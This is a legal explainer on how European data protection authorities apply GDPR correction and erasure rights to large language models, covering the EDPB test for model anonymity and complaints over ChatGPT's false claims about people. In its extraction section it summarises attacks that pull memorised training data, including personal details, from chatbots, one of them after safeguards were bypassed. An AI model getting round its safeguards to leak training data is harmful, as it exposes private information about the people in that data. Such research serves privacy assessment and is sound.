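# European data protection authorities on GDPR erasure rights and large language models

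## The rights a person has and who enforces them

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gives people rights over the information that companies and public bodies hold or use about them. They can have false information corrected and, in certain cases, have information deleted. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have tried to use these rights against large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Typically, someone types a person's name into a chatbot, and the answer contains something false about that person, or something true and private. The person then asks the company to remove the statement. European regulators disagree about how much the company must do, particularly about whether the request applies to the trained model or only to the data and answers around it.

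### What a person can ask for

The GDPR covers only personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The law calls that person the data subject. A description such as "the only dentist in the village" may be enough to identify someone without a name. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes at the head of the law, a person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Information that fails this test is anonymous, and the GDPR does not cover it. The GDPR also does not cover information about the dead.

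Untrue information about a person is personal data too. Otherwise, a right to correct inaccurate personal data would make little sense. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators agree common positions, refers expressly to personal data that may be "accurate or inaccurate" in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

The duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing is defined broadly and includes storing, retrieving, using and disclosing data. Even if nobody complains, Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, having regard to the purpose of the processing. The words "reasonable" and "purpose" leave the controller some room to argue, but Article 5(2) requires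 it to demonstrate that it complies.

A person can sensibly start with an access request under Article 15. The company must confirm whether it processes data about the person, supply a copy of that data, and name the recipients or the kinds of recipient. If it did not collect the data from the person, it must also disclose what it knows about where the data came from. Article 16 gives the person a right to rectification, which means having inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement.

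Erasure, under Article 17, is narrower than its nickname, "the right to be forgotten", suggests. The person needs one of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them;
- the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person objects under Article 21 and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds;
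- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires erasure;
- the controller collected the data while offering an online service directly to a child.

Inaccuracy is not on the list of grounds for erasure. Someone whose only complaint is that a statement is false must therefore either start from Article 16 and the accuracy principle, under which erasure is one of two remedies, or argue that keeping false data was itself unlawful.

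A controller can refuse an erasure request that has a valid ground if an exception applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the exceptions: freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Each applies only as far as the processing is necessary for that purpose, and the research exception applies only where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Freedom of expression is the exception most likely to matter for a chatbot. It would probably apply if a minister wanted a true report of a conviction removed, but probably not if a private person wanted an invented conviction removed. The details vary by country because EU law leaves each member state to reconcile data protection with free expression. Where national exemptions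 differ, Recital 153 provides that the law of the member state to which the controller is subject should apply.

The ground about objections is the one that many people in a training dataset could use. A company that collects text from the web rarely has the consent of everyone mentioned in it. It can instead rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which requires no consent but does require the company to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. Anyone whose data it processes on that basis may object under Article 21, for reasons connected with their own situation. A stalking victim whose address appears in an old forum post would have such a reason. The company must then stop processing the data unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If it has no overriding grounds, it must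 also delete the data under Article 17(1)(c), subject to the exceptions above. While the objection is unresolved, the person can demand under Article 18 that the company store the data and do almost nothing else with them. A person can demand the same while a company checks a disputed fact.

The company has one month from receiving a request to tell the person what it has done. It can take up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. If it refuses, it must explain why within the first month and tell the person that they may complain to a regulator or go to court. The company cannot charge for any of this unless it can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it can show that it cannot tell which data belong to the person, it may decline the request until the person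 supplies enough information to find them.

### Four places where the data may sit

Applying these rights to a chatbot requires knowing what there is to delete. The discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* by the HmbBfDI, the data protection commissioner of the German city-state of Hamburg, describes how the models work. Software first cuts text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes four tokens: "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller". During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, of which a modern model has billions. After enough rounds, the weights capture which tokens tend to follow which others in a given context. For instance,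 the German fragment "gel" can be followed by "ogen" to make "gelogen" ("lied") or by "b" to make "gelb" ("yellow").

The model answers questions the same way, except that its weights no longer change. It receives the user's question, called the prompt, as tokens and calculates probabilities for the next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. No step looks up a record about the person, so a chatbot can produce a fluent biography containing events that appear in no source.

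The model is also only one part of an AI system, which includes an interface, input and output filters, and often a search tool. The HmbBfDI noted that the system may add text from a database or a web search to the user's question before the model processes it. Data about a person can therefore be in the training dataset, the weights, the prompt (including any retrieved text), and the output. Regulators disagree about whether the weights legally contain personal data, but a request has to deal with them either way.

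In 2019 a local news site reported that Ilse Varga, a hypothetical dentist in Graz, had lost her licence. The site had confused her with someone else, and it corrected the report a week later. By then an AI company had copied the original page into its training dataset, and it trained a model on that dataset. A forum post repeating the story is still online. When a patient now asks the company's chatbot whether Dr Varga is a good dentist, it searches the web, adds the forum post to its prompt, and answers that she lost her licence.

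If the company deletes the news page from its training dataset, the existing model does not change, because training has finished and the weights are a separate file. The deletion helps only with models trained later. If the forum's owner removes the post, the search tool finds nothing, but the model may still produce the story if training left enough of a trace in the weights. A filter that blocks any answer linking her name to a lost licence would keep the claim out of answers to her patients, but it would not change the dataset or the weights, and anyone running the same model without the filter might still get the claim. If engineers managed to alter the weights so that the model no longer produced the story, the search tool could still retrieve it from the forum, and the next model could be trained on it again from the uncleaned dataset.

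The false answer may also stay in the company's logs as part of the patient's conversation, and it may enter a future dataset if the company trains on conversations. The problem is harder if no page ever reported a lost licence and the model generated the claim from patterns in text about dentists and disciplinary cases. Dr Varga could then search the training data for the false sentence and find nothing to delete. A removal request can therefore mean at least four technical jobs, and a company can truthfully report that it has done one of them while the statement keeps appearing.

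### Who decides

If the company refuses, Dr Varga can complain to a supervisory authority, the GDPR's term for a public data protection regulator. Every member state has at least one, and they must by law be independent of government. She can choose the authority where she lives, where she works or where the infringement took place. She can also have a non-profit organisation act for her. Several people have done this through the Vienna campaign group noyb over false answers from ChatGPT.

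The Austrian authority would take her complaint but would often not run the case. When a company's processing affects people in several countries, Article 56 gives the lead to the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about the processing and has the power to carry them out. Many technology companies have chosen Dublin for their main establishment, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission described itself in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) as lead authority for many of the world's leading technology companies.

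The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which settles it by a two-thirds majority within one month, or two in a complex case. If the members cannot reach that majority in time, a simple majority is enough. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision in line with the result. The GDPR sets no such deadline for the investigation itself, only a duty to act "without delay", and a case can remain at that stage for years. In the meantime, the complainant can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or leaves her without news for three months.

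A national regulator can sometimes act without the lead authority. It can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, if the lead authority decides not to take the case. In an emergency, it can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each regulator may act in its own country, as Italy's Garante did when it opened its case over ChatGPT in 2023.

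Dr Varga can also go to court, where the lead authority rule does not apply. Under Article 79 she can sue the company in Austria without first complaining to a regulator, and under Article 82 she can claim compensation for damage, including non-material damage such as distress. If the authorities reject her complaint, the Austrian authority must issue the rejection, so she can challenge it in an Austrian court and does not need to hire a lawyer in Dublin.

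### What each kind of document is worth

Much of the argument about language models has taken place in documents that differ widely in legal force. A discussion paper is not binding, and the HmbBfDI wrote that its own "aims to stimulate further debate". Companies in Hamburg can use the paper to judge how their regulator is likely to decide, but regulators in Rome or Dublin do not have to follow it.

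An EDPB opinion carries more weight, but it does not bind companies. Any national authority can request one on a question of general application, and Ireland did so in September 2024 for the opinion on AI models. The EDPB addressed that opinion to the authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it while assessing each model case by case. Meta challenged a different EDPB opinion, on websites that make users choose between accepting tracking and paying. The EU's General Court held that such an opinion "does not produce binding legal effects vis-à-vis third parties", as reported in MLex's *Meta's appeal against EU privacy watchdogs' 'consent or pay' opinion rejected* (2025). Meta also failed to obtain damages, according to *The Court of Justice of the European Union rejects the claims* on the Icelandic government's site, island.is. Meta appealed in July 2025, according to LexisNexis'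 *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025). However, if an authority does not follow an opinion, Article 65 allows another authority concerned, or the European Commission, to take the matter back to the EDPB for a binding decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that WhatsApp could directly challenge before the EU courts the EDPB's first binding decision of 2021, which concerned the company. It sent the case back to the General Court for a ruling on the substance.

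An order from a supervisory authority binds the company that receives it, and the company can be fined if it disobeys. If the order results from the cross-border procedure, the company must comply in all its EU establishments. The company can appeal to the courts of the authority's country, which can annul the order, so an order under appeal is weaker evidence of what the law requires than one that a court has upheld. A national court's judgment settles the dispute between the parties, but only the Court of Justice can give an interpretation of the GDPR that every national court and regulator must follow.

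The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But they would write into the law that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. noyb's *AI* (2026) criticizes this as making AI processing automatically lawful. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) sees a less drastic change, in which the balancing test would remain because it is part of legitimate interest, and the right to object would cover all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. If that reading is right, more people than today could seek erasure by objecting to the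 processing.

Another clause is directly relevant to Dr Varga's problem, but only for sensitive data such as health records. A company that finds such data left over in its AI training material would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the AI's outputs and away from third parties. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

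## Deciding whether a model contains personal data

Dr Varga's request can apply to the model itself only if the weights contain personal data about her. If they do, the AI company is processing her data for as long as it keeps a copy of the model. Otherwise, her request covers only the training dataset, the prompts and the answers. Hamburg's commissioner concluded in July 2024 that language models contain no personal data. Five months later, the EDPB adopted a test for whether a model is free of personal data, which most general-purpose chatbots would have difficulty passing.

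### Hamburg's argument

The HmbBfDI put forward three theses. The first is that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one on a server is not "processing" under the GDPR, although the AI system around it must comply whenever it handles personal data, particularly in its output. The second is that people therefore cannot exercise their GDPR rights against the model itself, only over the system's input and output. The third is that developers must comply with the GDPR when they train on personal data, but a breach during training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

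Most of the HmbBfDI's position depends on its claim that a model stores no personal data, which it bases on how models use tokens. The name "Mia Müller" appears nowhere in a model as text. The weights only make the token "ller" more likely to follow " Mü" than "he", which would give "Mühe", the German for "effort". To the HmbBfDI, this is a pattern in the German language and contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller. The same fragments also appear in unrelated words, as "ogen" does in "gelogen" ("lied") and "personenbezogen" ("relating to a person"). On this account, training turns statements about individuals into general patterns.

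The HmbBfDI then compared tokens with things that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. An IP address links online activity to a device and so to a person. A vehicle identification number identifies one particular car and leads indirectly to its owner. Both look meaningless to most people but exist to identify something specific, which the HmbBfDI called "a targeted association". It argued that tokens and the relationships between them have no such function, so the weights do not "relate" to anyone and there is no need to ask how easily someone could identify a person from them.

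This argument considers pieces that are too small. A single letter on a page has no more individual content than "ller", yet a page of letters can be a medical record. The argument should consider what the whole arrangement conveys, and in a model that arrangement is billions of weights working together. The Court's case law also covers more than identifiers. In *Nowak*, which the HmbBfDI cites, the Court held that a candidate's exam answers were personal data, because information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The commissioner explains that exam answers serve to evaluate a particular candidate. That addresses purpose, but a model that can produce a true sentence about Mia Müller seems linked to her through content.

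Some critics had compared model weights with encrypted text, which is still personal data for anyone who has the key. The HmbBfDI rejected the comparison because encryption matches every plaintext with exactly one ciphertext, so the right key restores everything, whereas no key restores a training dataset from a model. The distinction is correct, but incomplete data can still be personal data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, liken training to compressing data into a ZIP file. A JPEG photograph is probably a better comparison, because a ZIP file restores the original exactly, while a JPEG discards detail and still shows a recognisable face.

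The HmbBfDI also had a fallback argument for cases in which a model does reproduce training data. It argued that a plausible sentence about a person is weak evidence of this, because the model may have produced it by coincidence. Reproducing training data typically takes a deliberate attack, and the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are legal and do not take disproportionate time, money and labour. An attacker needs expertise that ordinary users lack, and needs the training data, which developers rarely publish, to check whether an output is real or invented. Developers also block attacks once they learn of them, and deliberately getting around these protections may be an offence under section 202a of the German criminal code, which covers unauthorised access to protected data.

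Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in October 2023, in guidance that the HmbBfDI cites. It regarded a model as merely the result of processing personal data, comparable to a statistical report of only aggregate findings. But aggregate figures can reveal information about individuals. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) include the example of a company that publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team whose pay totals €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

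### The EDPB's test

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted much of Hamburg's technical description but reached a different legal conclusion. It agreed that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. But it said that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters as mathematical objects, which may differ from the original data and still retain its information (paragraph 31). It added that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection (paragraph 37).

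The disagreement is therefore about the word "relate". The HmbBfDI examined the weights, found nothing that points to a person, and stopped there. The EDPB asks what someone could obtain from the model using means reasonably likely to be used. Under paragraph 43, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, with little or no use of the query interface;
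- that someone obtains such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", so the test depends on the most exposed person in the dataset, not on the average risk. If strangers can readily obtain one person's private telephone number from the model, it fails the test, even if they can obtain nothing about millions of others. The likelihood of obtaining personal data need not be zero, however, and a purely theoretical attack does not make a model fail.

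A company cannot pass the assessment by securing only the chat interface. Paragraph 44 requires the assessment to consider direct access to the model, and paragraph 43 adds unintended reuse or disclosure, which would include a leak of the weights. An output filter can therefore help only with the second condition, which concerns queries. Under paragraph 46, an authority may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods.

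A company that claims its model contains no personal data has to supply the evidence. It can show that it left out unsuitable sources, removed personal data before training, or used differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. It can also attack its own model and report the results. But the EDPB warned in paragraph 55 that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

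If the documentation is missing or unconvincing and the authority cannot confirm that the company took effective measures, paragraph 57 allows it to find a breach of the accountability principle without first extracting anybody's data. This may be the biggest practical difference from Hamburg's approach, in which doubt about whether an output came from the training data favours the company.

### Chatbots that answer questions about people

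The EDPB also said that models designed to provide personal data about people in their training data can never be anonymous, whatever the test results (paragraph 29). Its examples are a model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. The second example seems to cover a chatbot that can answer "Who is Emmanuel Macron?" without searching the web.

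A developer could reply that it designed the model to handle language in general, that knowledge about people is a by-product, and that it trains the model to decline questions about private individuals. The opinion allows for this reply because it separates models designed to provide personal data from training from models that are not, and does not place general-purpose chatbots in either group.

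The reply is not very persuasive for a product that people use to look up facts. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model could not tell anyone that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without memorisation, so some memorisation is deliberate. Their example about a person uses GPT-J 6B, an older open model, which completed a sentence that called for the US president's last name with "Trump". The law professor Pesch (2025) goes further in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, arguing that developers design generative models to output parts of their training data, and that chatbot users can extract such data with a prompt as simple as "Who is…". Presidents and film stars are data subjects too, so paragraph 29 probably applies if a developer trains a model to answer factual questions about them from its weights. The case is weaker if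 the developer trains the model to look up every such answer on the web.

Even if paragraph 29 did not apply, those answers would count as personal data obtained through queries, and the model would probably fail the test in paragraph 43. Where paragraph 29 does apply, test results or documentation cannot be used to show that the model contains no personal data.

Not every language model is personal data. Pesch accepts that a model can be anonymous even if data can be extracted from it, as long as identifying someone is not reasonably likely. Pesch considers a transcription feature in a messaging app far less likely to reveal training data than a public general-purpose model.

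### What researchers have extracted

Whether extraction is realistic is partly an empirical question. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions the model began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. OpenAI does not publish that data, so the researchers compared the output with about nine terabytes of web text and counted only long exact matches. They spent about $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as names, email addresses and telephone numbers.

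The HmbBfDI objected that the $200 covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise, time and salaries, or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. This is a fair objection about the study's cost, but the researchers needed the comparison to prove memorisation to other scientists. A stalker who gets a telephone number from a chatbot can check it by calling, and the developer already has the training data to compare against.

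A more recent experiment found memorisation in later commercial models, although it tested novels rather than personal data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, without the researchers bypassing their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

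Nolte and colleagues report that models are more likely to memorise text that their training data repeats often. Harry Potter appears online in many copies, so the fact that these models can recite it does not show that they can recite the life of a dentist in Graz. Larger models also memorise more, and longer prompts elicit more memorised text. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data verbatim, a range too wide to settle any individual case. A single news page about Dr Varga that was online for one week may have left no recoverable trace.

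Pesch similarly cautions that nobody can yet extract training data efficiently and systematically, or predict how much personal data existing models would yield. But according to the same submission, researchers have extracted some training data, including personal data, from every relevant pretrained language model. This is enough to create serious difficulty under the EDPB's test, which covers any data subject. It is much easier to show that a large public model reveals personal data about someone than to show that it contains any about a particular person, such as Dr Varga.

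The evidence also weakens Hamburg's point about illegal means. A user who types an ordinary question does not bypass any protection, and apparently neither does someone who studies weights that the developer has published for download. For illegal attacks, the EDPB draft presumes that people obey the law, but concrete evidence can rebut this presumption, such as weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the risk, or earlier breaches in comparable situations. The draft also lists rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people whose means may count. It notes that most documented re-identification techniques need limited resources and work on ordinary hardware, and that AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost further. An assessment from 2024 can therefore become outdated even if the model has not changed.

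### Where regulators and courts have moved since

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) may have abandoned its position. Pesch reported, citing two independent but unnamed sources, that it expressly did so at a 2025 hearing before the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in a case about Meta's AI training. This is a second-hand account of an oral statement, and a published withdrawal would be much stronger evidence.

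Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI, consulted on the question in 2025. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, two of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), concluded that personal data can be extracted from large language models. They described the connection to a person as present in the model in an abstract form that nobody can read directly. Their slides, which are not a formal decision, accept Hamburg's description of the technology but reach the EDPB's conclusion.

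France's authority, the CNIL, followed the EDPB's case-by-case approach in guidance finalised in July 2025. It expects developers who claim their models are anonymous to test them against extraction attacks. It also accepts that the safeguards around a non-anonymous model can sometimes be strong enough that use of the resulting system falls outside the GDPR. This could benefit a business that only uses a chatbot, but not the developer that holds the model's weights.

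In a copyright case, a German court has accepted that model weights can contain a text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data and only reflect what they learned from the dataset as a whole. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the lyrics existed in the models only as probability values. Data protection authorities do not have to follow the ruling, because it concerned whether the models contained a work, not whether information relates to an identifiable person, which is the test under the GDPR. But the court did reject an argument very close to Hamburg's, that a text split into token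 probabilities is no longer in the model.

The Court of Justice has not decided whether a language model contains personal data. Its most relevant recent judgment is *EDPS v SRB* of 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people concerned. The EDPB took the judgment into account in its draft guidelines, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC.

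Applied to AI, this could help a company that uses a model for a narrow task and has no realistic way to extract anything from it, but it helps a developer much less. The EDPB reads the judgment to mean that if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass information to someone who may be able to identify the people concerned, the information is also indirectly personal for that organisation. A developer that publishes its model's weights could therefore not rely on its own inability to extract data if some of the people who download them can extract it.

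The draft guidelines, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, also offer a way to separate what a model has retained about someone from what it generates from general patterns. The company compares what two models reveal about Dr Varga, one trained on the original dataset and the other on the same dataset without anything about her. If only the first model produces the story about her licence, the story relies on her data, and the weights relate to her. If both are equally likely to produce it, it comes from general patterns. The story is then still personal data, because it is about her, but it does not make the model personal data.

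Training a second large model to settle one complaint would be extremely expensive. The EDPB draft also allows a company to trace how the inference arises or, if neither method is possible, to show that it could have come from general knowledge. For Dr Varga, the result would depend on whether the model learned the story from the 2019 news page or invented it, which she cannot see from outside. If the model learned it from the page, she has an argument that the weights contain her data, but if it invented the story, she may have a claim only about the answer.

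The 2024 opinion is less favourable to the company on this point. In paragraph 38, the EDPB expects evidence that no output relates to people whose data the developer used in training, and paragraph 37 expressly includes inaccurate, statistically inferred data. Read literally, these paragraphs would cover an invented story about Dr Varga if her name appeared anywhere in the training data.

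## Answering a request to correct or erase

OpenAI had to start answering requests like Dr Varga's more than a year before the HmbBfDI or the EDPB took a position on what a model contains. In March 2023 Italy's Garante temporarily barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy, and in April it set conditions for lifting the ban.

### Italy's conditions and OpenAI's reply

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to provide an online tool for people about whom ChatGPT produced inaccurate data, whether or not they used the service. The tool had to let them have the data corrected or, if the technology of the time made correction impossible, erased. The order also required a tool for objecting to the use of their data in training and in running the service.

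Erasure is a strange fallback if it means changing the model, because removing a false birth date from the weights is probably no easier than replacing it with the right one. The condition makes more sense if the company can comply by keeping the date out of answers, but the Garante did not say where the date had to be erased.

OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had set up a form for objections and erasure requests. It was still researching rectification, but people could request it by email or through the same form. In a press release that day, the Garante reported that OpenAI considered it technically impossible, for now, to rectify inaccuracies. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* reports that OpenAI warned on the form that a request did not guarantee removal from ChatGPT's outputs.

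When the Garante asked again in October 2023, OpenAI gave a different answer. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that OpenAI said it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. Where this did not work, OpenAI said, it excluded the personal information from the output altogether. It also said that it could not leave all personal information out of training, because the model needed it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

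The national authorities had meanwhile set up a taskforce within the EDPB to coordinate their ChatGPT investigations. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce said that technical impossibility cannot justify failing to comply with the GDPR. It found OpenAI's warnings to users about unreliable answers useful, but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). It noted that OpenAI does not necessarily train ChatGPT to be factually accurate, but that users are likely to take its answers about people as fact.

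The report did not specify what would be sufficient, and it offered only "preliminary views", as William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report* points out. Its statement about impossibility also leaves companies some room, because the accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps. A company can still argue that a particular step costs too much for what it achieves, but it cannot use technical impossibility as a reason to do nothing.

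### Three complaints about false answers

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed that he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for Schrems, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. OpenAI answered that it could not, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking everything about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held about Schrems or where the data came from.

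This refusal is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told the Garante five months earlier. If OpenAI could sometimes correct inaccuracies by fine-tuning, it should have been able to explain why it could not do so for one date. It may have had a good reason, since fine-tuning on a single fact can fail or disturb other answers, but it said only that the correction was impossible.

The second noyb complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly named his home town, said he had three sons, and gave roughly the right age gap between the two supposed victims. When Holmen complained to OpenAI, it sent a standard reply.

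noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. OpenAI's response, in BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, was that the complaint related to an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since improved its accuracy.

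noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped making the accusation once it began searching the web for information about people. Its objection in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) is that OpenAI may have hidden the false information without removing it, and that the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as much as to data it shares. That is correct as a statement of law. But it helps Holmen only if the false story is in the model or in some other file, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear even how ChatGPT produced the true details.

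A similar complaint was already pending in Poland. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik had filed it in August 2023, and the Polish authority opened an investigation the following month. It announced that ChatGPT had generated false information about the complainant, that OpenAI had not corrected it, and that the complainant could not find out which of his data ChatGPT processed.

None of the three complaints is known to have led to a decision. The Polish investigation had not produced one by March 2025, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025). In the Schrems case, the Austrian authority attempted a settlement, then concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still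 listed it as pending that December. The Holmen complaint has also gone to the DPC, and in late November 2026 noyb listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025.

### Whether an invented statement can be inaccurate

In the Holmen complaint, noyb quotes a warning in OpenAI's terms that output may not accurately reflect "real people, places, or facts" because machine learning is probabilistic. noyb reads this as an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy principle. A defender of OpenAI could argue instead that the chatbot predicts plausible text, and that a prediction is not a record that can be wrong in the way a bank's file on a customer can.

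In *Nowak*, a case about exam answers, the Court of Justice held that a candidate cannot use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam. Whether data are accurate depends on their purpose, and exam answers serve to show what the candidate knew, including any mistakes. By the same reasoning, a stored chat could be an accurate record of what ChatGPT produced, even if every sentence in it is false.

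The comparison fails for the answer itself. People ask "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" because they want to know who he is, not what a language model will generate, and OpenAI offers the product for such questions. The result would be different if a user had requested a crime story with a villain of that name, because the user would know the text was fiction.

Even the HmbBfDI accepts that a person who types their name into a chatbot and gets incorrect information has a right to rectification of the answer. It exempts only the model itself from the accuracy principle.

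Timing is a harder problem, because Article 16 seems to assume that the company already has something to correct, and the false sentence may not exist until somebody asks the question. A demand that a chatbot never make a false claim again is a demand for prevention. It fits better under the general duty in Article 5(1)(d) to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, which is the only provision that noyb accuses OpenAI of breaching in the Holmen complaint.

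### Four ways to deal with a wrong birth date

The Schrems request is a good test of the available remedies because it concerns one fact with one correct value. As with the story about Dr Varga, which remedy would work largely depends on whether the wrong birth date came from a web page or was a guess. A guess is plausible because biographies usually include a birth date.

**Output filter.** A filter leaves the weights unchanged. The one OpenAI described would have blocked every true statement about Schrems along with the wrong date, which is disproportionate for one error about a public figure. Filters on names also block answers about other people with the same name. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off any answer containing certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely said was convicted of bribery.

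A narrower filter now seems feasible, in which a second model reads each draft answer and removes only a birth date attached to Schrems's name. Under Hamburg's reading, this would satisfy the erasure request because the false date would no longer appear in the output. It would not correct the date, since users would get no date at all. Under the EDPB's reading, the filter would also be enough for erasure if the model had guessed the date. If the model had learned it from its training data, the date could still be in the weights, and OpenAI would have answered only part of the request.

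**Web search.** If the search tool finds a page with the correct date, the model will usually use it. Of the four remedies, only this one can correct the answer without anyone identifying the error first. It works only if a reliable page exists and the system runs a search, and it doesn't help a business that runs the same model without a search tool. Hamburg's commissioner could accept this remedy if the correct date appeared reliably. For the EDPB, web search, like a filter, improves the answer but leaves in place whatever the model retained.

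**Editing and unlearning.** Engineers can also try to change the model's weights. Editing replaces one fact with another, which roughly corresponds to rectification. Unlearning tries to make the model behave as if it had never seen the fact, which is closer to erasure. The HmbBfDI doubted that either could work, writing that nobody can make targeted changes to a model's parameters without risking its overall functionality. It cited an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. But Anthropic strengthened that feature on purpose, so the result is weak evidence about small, careful changes. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues had already edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, with limited effects on other facts.

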